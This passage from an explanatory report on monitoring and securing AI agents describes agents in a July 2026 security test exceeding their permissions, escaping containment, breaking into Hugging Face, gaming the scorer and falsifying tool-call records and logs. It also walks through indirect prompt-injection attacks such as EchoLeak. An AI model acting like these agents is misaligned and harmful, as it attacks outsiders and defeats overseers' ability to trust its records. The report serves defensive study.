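The general formula, where h is the share of calls that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, is:

share of alarms that are real = (h × d) / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

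The false alarms outnumber the real ones because there are 9,999 harmless calls for every harmful one. Improving detection barely changes this, while reducing false alarms helps a lot:

| Monitor | Harmful calls caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93 | about 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Both stages | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |
| Both stages, with half as many misses | 91 or 92 | about 4,000 | 2.2% |
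| Both stages, with half as many false alarms | 83 | about 2,000 | 4% |

The second stage removes some 81,000 false alarms but also about ten real detections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spent two minutes on each of the 4,083 remaining alarms, the review would take 136 hours, or 17 eight-hour days. Reviewing all the alarms from the first stage at the same rate would take well over a year of full-time work.

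In Claude Code's auto mode, most alarms never reach a person. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its call and looks for a safer way to do the task. Claude Code prompts the user to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm usually leads to just one retry, so a monitor can be worth running even if 98% of its alarms are false.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how many calls are harmful. If 1,000 of the million calls were harmful, the same monitor would catch 830, and 17% of its alarms would be real. A company can raise that percentage by sending only the riskier kinds of call to the monitor, as Anthropic does when it lets file searches through unchecked.

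Rates per call and rates per run aren't interchangeable. If an agent makes 300 checked calls for one request, and the false alarm rate is 0.4% per call, the run has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. A monitor that stopped the run at the first alarm would make such an agent impractical, because false alarms would end most of its runs.

### Approval fatigue

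The alternative to an automatic check is to ask the user, but people who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them carefully, which is known as approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests.

Users who approve most commands aren't necessarily careless, because most of the commands are safe. However, Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They seem to read plans more closely than repeated requests to run commands.

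Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were joining a coding study. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, but never ran it. The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
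|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the software had required approval from both, it would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can therefore explain only part of the failure, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood the commands. None of their own files were at risk in the test environment, so people guarding their own work might do better. Anthropic was comparing its own product, auto mode, with human approval, and the experiment didn't measure how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked.

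Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one, with deleting rows from a working database as an example of serious harm. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

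Some users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and 43% of active command-line users had set rules that let an agent run almost any program without asking. Without a classifier, even an imperfect one, these users would probably have no check on what their agents do.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its figures on plans suggest that one way to improve such reviews is to ask people for fewer decisions, each about something they can understand.

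### Choosing which actions to audit

A language model doesn't get tired, but running one on every action costs money. Zhang and colleagues, whose isolated logging design keeps agents from editing their own records, tested a cheaper arrangement. Fixed rules select suspicious actions, such as an outgoing message after the agent has read sensitive data. A language model then audits only those actions, using the task description and the agent's recent history, including its reasoning.

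Researchers replayed 149 recorded runs of office tasks, 81 of them harmful, in which simulated colleagues sometimes pressed the agent to do something unsafe. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Method | Harmful runs detected | False alarms | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Audit actions chosen by the first version of the rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |
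| Audit actions chosen by the improved rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also improved the rules and its own auditing instructions by studying failures in a separate set of runs. Compared with auditing everything, the final version used 69% fewer tokens and raised half as many false alarms, but it missed more harmful runs.

More than half of the test runs were harmful, probably a far higher share than in ordinary use. If only 10 of 10,000 runs were harmful, auditing every action with the same detection and false-alarm rates would catch about 8 of them and raise about 1,180 false alarms. The improved rules would catch about 7 and raise about 590 false alarms.

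The model caught ten harmful runs only when it audited every action. In five of these, the rules had skipped the action that mattered. Two of those actions were clicks in a web browser. The log recorded a number for the button or link but not its text, so no rule could have flagged them as dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues also counted a request as a detection whenever the safety filter of the auditor's provider refused it. The filter refused some requests, mostly those containing harmful runs. For the improved rules, 14 of the 59 detections were refusals, and without them the rate could be as low as 55.6%. In one case, the filter blocked a task that asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", then let it through once the researchers deleted that word. Blocking an action when the auditor refuses to judge it is a sensible precaution, but a refusal is little evidence of how well the auditor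 understands the record.

The test cases are probably easier than those in a real office, because the researchers kept only the runs on which two earlier graders agreed and left out those where an agent attempted something unsafe without completing it. The false alarm rate also varied more than the table shows. On another set of runs, the improved rules had a rate of 24.2%.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

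Once an investigator knows that a run went wrong, they have to find the step that caused the failure, a task researchers call failure attribution. Most failures are unintentional, so this is closer to debugging than to catching misconduct, but tracing a wrong payment to its origin takes the same skill.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the errors, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

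They then gave the logs to language models in three ways. The first method supplied the whole log at once. The second supplied it one step at a time until the model reported a mistake. The third asked which half of the log contained the error, then repeated the question on that half until one step remained. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step with the error was right 14.2% of the time. On logs from the benchmark's one hand-built system, the best method found the step 8.77% of the time.

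Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave Who&When logs to models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The best score for finding the step responsible for the failure was 52.4% on short logs, which averaged 9 steps, and 39.3% on longer logs, which averaged 29. The scores on the longer logs are consistent with a sample of only 28, in which one more correct answer would raise a score by 3.6 percentage points.

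An agent that makes hundreds of calls leaves a far longer log than either group. Even so, a tool that finds the right step four times in ten could save time for an investigator who checks its answers, though it would be a poor basis for deciding who should be liable for a mistake.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the right step from the activations of smaller open models, using a simple classifier called a probe. On short logs, Qwen 7B named the right step at most 14.3% of the time when asked, while a probe on its activations found it 47.6% of the time. The activations evidently contain useful information that is missing from the written answer. But the researchers trained the probes on labeled logs from the same benchmark, so the probes may also have learned where errors tend to occur in it.

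Some of the difficulty comes from the logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but leaves out the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of its cases for this reason. They collected 220 failed runs with complete records and tested how much each part of the record helped:

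| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without information about the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Letting the model rerun part of the task to test its hypotheses raised the step figure to 33%. The missing inputs made a bigger difference, and they are easy to keep because the harness assembles every input before it runs the model.

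Chen and colleagues also assign blame by a different rule from Who&When. Suppose one agent copies the wrong amount from the plumber's invoice, and a second agent, which is supposed to check amounts, approves the payment. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is the copying mistake, because correcting it would have prevented the wrong payment. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the mistake was still recoverable until the check failed. Both answers fit the same record, so investigators have to agree on a rule before they can judge whether a tool has found the right step.

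## How tools enlarge what a system can do and what can be done to it

To answer a plumber's email, a mail assistant needs tools that search the mailbox, open messages and send replies. Anyone who knows the user's email address can put text in that mailbox, so these tools also give strangers a way to influence the assistant. Whatever they get it to do, it does with the user's permissions.

### What an agent can read, change and send

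Suppose the assistant can also use the household's files, calendar and bank account. Its action surface then includes:

| Part | What the assistant can do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open mail, files and bank statements | It takes in text that strangers wrote |
| Change | Move appointments, edit and delete files | It deletes the only copy of a tax return |
| Send | Email people, fill in web forms, pay bills | It emails a bank statement to the wrong person |

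Reading and sending overlap more than the table shows. To fetch a web page, a browser sends the page's address to a server, and an address can contain other text, such as a door code. Whoever runs the server can then find the code in its log. The GET-only browser that OpenAI released with ChatGPT plugins in 2023 could not submit forms, but any browser that can visit an address the model chooses can send data out.

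An agent acts on other systems with credentials, such as passwords and login tokens, that often allow more than the task requires. A token for a mail account may let the agent delete every message when it only needs to send one reply. Some credentials also give access to others. Password-reset links arrive by email, so an agent that can read a user's mail may be able to get into the user's other accounts. An agent may also choose broader access than it needs, as one at Anthropic did when a user asked only to read billing data.

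Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email or revealing a password. Others can be undone only if someone set up the system to allow it, so deleting a file is much less serious if the folder keeps old versions. Developers also try to train models to be careful with such actions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that this model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse.

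An agent with tools can cause harm even when no one is attacking it. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes tests by government AI institutes that include ordinary requests with a hidden hazard. In one, the user asks an agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contains a password. In another, the agent has to send information to a person who shares a name with several others. An agent that makes a mistake in these tasks can publish the password or send the information to the wrong person, while a chatbot without tools could only show the user a bad draft.

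### How a stranger's text becomes an action

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text reaches the model through a tool. Against the mail assistant, it might work like this:

1. The attacker emails the user a message that looks like an invoice but also contains instructions for an AI assistant.
2. The user asks the assistant to deal with this week's invoices.
3. The assistant calls the tool that opens messages, and the harness adds the attacker's text to the prompt.
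4. The model treats the attacker's text as part of its task. It outputs a call that would email a bank statement to the attacker.
5. The harness checks that the assistant has permission to send email, and runs the call.

The user has done nothing unusual, and the attacker has never logged in to anything.

The fourth step is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison explains that models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but they cannot reliably tell whose instructions matter. A harness can mark the email as untrusted, and developers can train models to ignore instructions in text marked this way. But the mark is just more text, so it can't guarantee that the model will ignore the email's instructions.

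Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent separation.

The resulting call can look entirely proper in the record. In the example, the record would accurately show that the mail assistant, acting for user 4471, used a tool it was allowed to use. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone with less authority tricks it into using its own legitimate authority.

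Nian and colleagues describe responsibility for an action as a chain that can run from the user through the agent and its tools to an outside service. Someone who plants text in a message the agent opens joins this chain without an account, so they won't appear in any of the identity fields. The evidence is in the result of the earlier call that opened the message. OpenTelemetry makes storing results optional, and if the harness doesn't store them, the log may contain no trace of the attacker. If the user clicked "approve" without reading the draft, the log will also contain a genuine approval.

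### The lethal trifecta

Willison gives a simple test for whether an agent is open to data theft. The danger comes from combining three abilities, which he calls the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

An attacker can steal private data through a model only if the model can access that data, reads untrusted content that the attacker can use to reach it, and has a way to send the data out.

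People can easily assemble all three by accident, because each tool seems reasonable by itself. Willison worries that the Model Context Protocol encourages users to mix tools from different sources. Even a single connection can provide all three. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offered one that let an agent read private code, read public issues, which anyone can write, and create pull requests, which are proposed code changes. Researchers showed that an attacker could use these pull requests to get the private data out.

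The number of possible routes for data theft grows quickly as a system gains tools. Suppose an office assistant has three tools that bring in outside text, four that read private data and two that send data out. A theft needs one of each, so there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible routes.

Now the company adds a shell, a tool that runs any command on a computer, and gives it network access. The shell can fetch a web page, read a private file and send data, so it belongs in all three groups. The number of routes rises to 4 × 5 × 3 = 60. Of the 36 new routes, the shell does one of the three jobs in 26, two jobs in nine, and all three in one.

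The shell also makes it harder to reduce the number of routes. Before the company added it, removing both sending tools would have left none. With the shell, removing them still leaves 4 × 5 × 1 = 20.

This count of routes does not measure risk. Twenty-four routes that all end in a message the user reads carefully may be safer than one that nobody supervises. Some routes are much easier to use than others, since anyone can send an email but few people can edit the company's documents. An attacker needs only one route that works, so closing half of them may not halve the danger. Counting the routes is most useful for listing what someone has to check before connecting another tool.

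### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally

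An agent that needs all three should not run on its own. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or some other reliable check must validate them.

Property C is broader than the third part of Willison's trifecta. The Rule of Two covers an attack that gets an agent to delete a company's customer database, but the trifecta doesn't, because the attacker hasn't sent any data anywhere.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, and each way of complying gives something up:

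| Property removed | What the assistant does | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads mail only from trusted senders | A new plumber's first invoice never reaches the assistant |
| B | Works without sensitive data, for example in a test environment | It cannot search the user's own mail |
| C | Sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | The user has to read drafts or keep a list of recipients |

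Each of these safeguards can fail. A trusted friend may forward a message that an attacker wrote, so a list of trusted senders doesn't guarantee that the text is safe. Approval depends on people reading what they approve, and Meta itself mentions users who blindly confirm warnings.

An agent can sometimes move from one pair of properties to another in the same session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet, then loses its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the text of the web pages stays in the prompt. If communication were restored later, the agent would have that text, access to internal systems and the ability to communicate all at once.

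The rule is meant only to prevent the worst results of prompt injection. Meta says it is not sufficient against spam, excessive permissions or an agent's own mistakes. A browsing agent with no private data satisfies the rule, but a planted instruction could still make the agent post nonsense on a public forum.

### Leaks in products people use

By June 2025, Willison had listed 17 products and features in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel attackers used to get the data out. The models could still follow planted instructions after such a fix.

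In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal documents. Its answer would then include an image address containing internal data, and the employee's browser would fetch the image without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

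EchoLeak is a problem for anyone who relies on tool calls to find out what an agent did. The browser sent the data while displaying the answer, so Copilot did not need to call a sending tool. A log of its calls could contain a search of the company's mail and nothing that looked like a leak.

Willison describes a later demonstration that used more tools, in which the security firm PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in 2025. The researchers hid instructions in tiny type on a web page that looked like a guide for programmers. The agent read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them to a malicious site through a second agent that had a browser. Each of these steps has a legitimate use in programming.

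Both cases were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that the attacks work but not how often criminals use them. An agent can also find a route out by itself, as when one at Anthropic tried to publish a report on a public site.

### How often injections succeed

AgentDojo, the 2024 collection of agent tests that Kekatos and colleagues used, measures attacks like these and defences against them. According to VentureBeat, attacks on its 97 tasks succeeded 17.6% of the time against an agent with no defence, and 1.75% when Meta added two filters, one that looks for injected text and one that checks whether the agent is still doing its task.

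Developers now publish their own figures, which depend heavily on the test:

| Model and setting | Attacker's effort | Success without added safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, web browser | Up to 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% of attacks | 1.4% of attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 attempts | 0% | not needed |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 attempt | 17.8% | not given |
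| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from Anthropic, and VentureBeat took the others from Anthropic's system card of February 2026. Attacks on the same model never succeeded in one setting but succeeded most of the time in another, so a single success rate for a model means little unless the setting is also given.

More attempts give an attacker a better chance of success, but the attempts are not independent. If each had a separate 17.8% chance of succeeding, the attacker's overall chance would pass 78.6% after about eight attempts. In roughly a fifth of cases, all 200 attempts failed, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

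Models have improved a good deal since then. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Cheaper models are catching up. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports this improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5.

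Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and real attackers may try things that the testers didn't. Even a low success rate can be worthwhile for an attacker, because sending another email costs almost nothing. If a planted message reached 100,000 assistants and worked on 0.1% of them, it would succeed 100 times.

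Prompt injections seem harder for a model to resist when they arrive through tools than when a user types them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly in chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content.

Companies' results are hard to compare because some describe a model alone and others a whole product. Anthropic, for example, tested Claude Fable 5.1 as users get it, with a classifier that can block a request and pass it to an older model. Scoring rules differ too. Seah and colleagues count an agent as failing if it refuses the user's harmless task because of the planted text. Without a rule like that, an agent could get a perfect security score by refusing everything.

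According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Willison distrusts filters that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% "is very much a failing grade". Attackers can keep trying until one attack gets through. The latest models stop well over 95% of attacks on several tests, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

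### Supervised and irreversible calls

How much harm a successful injection can do depends on what agents are allowed to do and who is watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 998,481 tool calls from software that customers had built on its models. Claude classified each call using the surrounding instructions and conversation:

- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
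- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is an upper bound. When Anthropic's researchers checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported that a person was involved when nobody was. Involvement is also a weak standard, since a person can be involved without looking at the call in question.

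The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible come to about 8,000 in the sample. At that rate, an agent that made 300 calls would take two or three irreversible actions, though such calls probably cluster in certain jobs, such as customer service. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where programmers can test changes and often reverse them, so the share of irreversible calls could rise as agents take on other work.

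A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but only 67% of calls for highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Anthropic found a related change in Claude Code as users gained experience. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Watching works well when a long programming task is drifting off course, but it is little help against a planted instruction to send an email, because the email is sent before anyone can react.

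Anthropic could only examine its customers' calls one at a time, so these figures don't show how many agents combined the three parts of the trifecta. A web request that carries a stolen password might count as an ordinary, reversible page visit. The data also ends in early 2026. Since then, as Willison notes, auto mode has become the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max and Team plans, so a classifier now makes many decisions people used to make.

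### What the defences cost

The oldest defence is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs for its task. The mail assistant could have a token that lets it read messages and reply to the user's contacts, but not delete anything or write to anyone else. If a planted instruction caused the assistant to try to email an attacker, the mail server would reject the message.

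Narrow permissions require someone to know in advance what the task needs. An assistant that can message only the user's contacts, for example, will have to stop and ask before it writes to a new plumber. People use agents partly to avoid planning every step, and each restriction makes them do some of that planning. Many Claude Code users let it run almost any program without asking, which suggests they find narrow permissions tiresome.

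An allow-list specifies which commands, files or addresses an agent can use and blocks or checks the rest. This barely limits routine work. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reports that allow-lists and sandboxing already cover many commands, so its classifier has to review only a small share of actions. Allow-lists limit open-ended work much more, since a research agent that can visit only 50 approved websites will miss most of what it was sent to find.

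An allow-list also has to be precise. Microsoft's product restricted which addresses the browser could load images from, but the EchoLeak researchers bypassed this by sending the data through a Microsoft service that was on the list. Meta recommends a stricter rule for a travel assistant, under which the agent opens only web addresses that a trusted source returned, and never one it has put together itself. This prevents the agent from writing private data into an address, but it also prevents ordinary uses such as filling in the dates on a hotel's booking page by editing the address.

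Sandboxes limit the damage after an injection succeeds. Sophos, a security company, describes a program called nono that keeps credentials out of the agent's memory and has the operating system enforce an allow-list from the moment the agent starts. The model cannot override the allow-list. But nono is designed for work on a developer's own computer, not for agents that run remotely for long periods. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can run its tools in separate containers if users turn this on, but the boundary is imperfect, according to its documentation. Some agents left their test environments in July 2026.

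CaMeL, a design that researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tries to give language models the separation between commands and data that databases have. It uses two models. For the plumber task, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The first model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the plumber's March invoice, takes the reply address from it and sends the reply.
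2. The second model reads the invoice and extracts the address. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the invoice cannot make it send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before sending the email, the software applies a fixed rule, for instance that the address must match one in the user's contacts. If it doesn't, the software blocks the email or asks the user.

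A forged invoice can still supply a false address, so the last step is necessary. But it cannot add a step, such as attaching a bank statement, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the invoice. An auditor can also compare the recorded calls with a plan that no stranger could have influenced.

The developers reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees in place, while a system without the defence completed 84%. The loss is modest, but some requests do not suit the design well. If a user says "do whatever the plumber's email asks", the first model cannot write the steps without reading the email. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules, and if these are too strict, the user will face more approval requests. Planted text can also still make a summary false.

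Designs like this have to be built into an application from the start. Willison points out that they don't help users who combine tools from different sources themselves, and he advises those users to avoid combining all three parts of the trifecta. For a mail assistant, that would mean giving up either most incoming mail or the ability to reply without asking the user.

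## What the records showed in two incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked outsiders during security tests at two organizations. Agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks later, agents at the UK's AISI tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. Transcripts recorded nearly everything the agents did, but neither organization discovered the attacks by reading the transcripts.

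### A package service becomes a message board

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden flag from the program it is attacking. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the access the company meant to give the agents. Each agent worked in its own container, a closed-off software environment with a command line and a way to install software packages. The container had no direct internet connection, but the agent could get packages from Artifactory, a program OpenAI ran on its research network to supply copies of public software.

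This was a compromise between containing the agents and giving them the packages they needed. The package service, which OpenAI had provided for fetching software, had to be able to reach the outside world for them. The agents all used the same service, and before July they shared a login, so they could leave text there for one another without breaking into anything. By exploiting flaws in the service, they could also make it contact other websites on their behalf.

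The first known message dates from May 12, when an agent in a training run lacked a file it needed and left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by May 26 agents had reached the internet through the service.

Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

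### When OpenAI noticed

The main events, in UTC, were:

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left messages for one another and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw some of both |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the package service | An alert led responders to the message board |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the service until it failed | A second alert led responders to an unauthorized administrator account |
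| July 8–10 | Reached the internet again, started a new message board and found Hugging Face users' credentials | OpenAI reports no alert |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A third alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |
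| July 20 | | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion |

On June 27, responders misjudged the evidence they had. They traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. This mistake may be easy to make during a hacking test, when people expect suspicious activity.

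On July 5, responders understood only part of the evidence. They found the unauthorized account, took the service offline, saved its storage and fixed the flaws they knew about. But the leaders of incident response did not yet know about the message board, which responders had identified eight days earlier. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

From July 8 to 13, there was plenty of evidence, but no one read it. Agents discussed the attack openly in their messages and reasoning. On the afternoon of July 11, one of them began running its own commands on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours, agents went from controlling one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access in several. They eventually downloaded four private code repositories.

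OpenAI was already monitoring some agents' chains of thought, mainly those of its internal coding agents rather than those of agents in research tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI designed the monitor knowing what had happened and doesn't say how many false alarms it would have raised.

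On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, although OpenAI's own transcripts already recorded the intrusion by its agents. OpenAI later gathered transcripts for outside investigators by searching for terms that included Hugging Face's web addresses. The same search on July 17 would probably have revealed the intrusion, but someone would first have had to suspect OpenAI's own agents.

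The alert on July 19 was about unusual activity by the package service's accounts. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package service. The two companies made the link by comparing their independent records. This was nine days after the first command ran on Hugging Face's server and 23 days after the first alert.

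### What the transcripts revealed about motive

OpenAI then let outsiders examine the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

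About 1,200 agents had used the board between July 8 and 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

The agents' reasoning suggested to METR that most of them wanted to learn how the test was scored. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, this was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely. Someone who saw only the calls might have assumed that the agents were stealing answers, which is largely how OpenAI describes the attack.

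The agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would read their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this check. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags.

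The transcripts also showed that the agents often recognized they were going beyond what they were allowed to do. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried.

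### Falsified tool calls

The agents expected someone to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Some transcripts showed a different command from the one that had run. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

Normally, the harness's copy of a request shows what the agent ran. But these agents had gained control of some of the software that carried out the requests, so the copy could be accurate and still not show what had happened. This violated Anderson's 1972 requirement that the checkpoint be tamper-proof.

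All the falsified calls that METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts. But a more skillful falsification might leave no sign. METR's automated search missed at least one known case, by the agent that had started the main message board.

Many agents also wanted to delete earlier entries because those entries showed the agents had already seen a flag. Some edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, which came from a separate logging system. METR saw no successful edit of those source records but could not rule one out.

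OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. That is hard to reconcile with METR's report, which found false outputs in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The two reports may be referring to different logs, but METR's evidence is more specific and includes examples and a count.

Reviewers usually use call records to check what an agent writes, but here the agents' written reasoning helped to expose the false calls. After a successful test, an agent would often write that the deception had worked. Agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought. An agent that expected someone to read its reasoning might have been less open.

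### The cost of reading the records

Most of the transcripts were very long, and many were several million tokens. One million tokens of ordinary English is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 1,300 transcripts were only that long, reading them would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This used roughly $400,000 of model credits, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free and raised the limit on the investigators' use of its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An outside investigator without the company's help would struggle to do the same.

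Safety filters also interfered with METR's work, because the transcripts were full of hacking, until OpenAI supplied a version of the model without the filters. Hugging Face's responders had a similar problem during their own investigation, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026).

The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, so checking their work was a large job.

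The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as a harmless diagnostic. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second said the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so METR could not rule out that it was misleading them about other agents' behavior. They noticed no specific lie but doubted they would have caught one. They thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But no one could have reviewed all the material by hand in six days, so the practical alternative was to leave most of it unread.

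### Limits on the outside investigators

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the messages in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. How well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company responded were also outside its scope. The account of who saw which alert, and why the test continued on June 27, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

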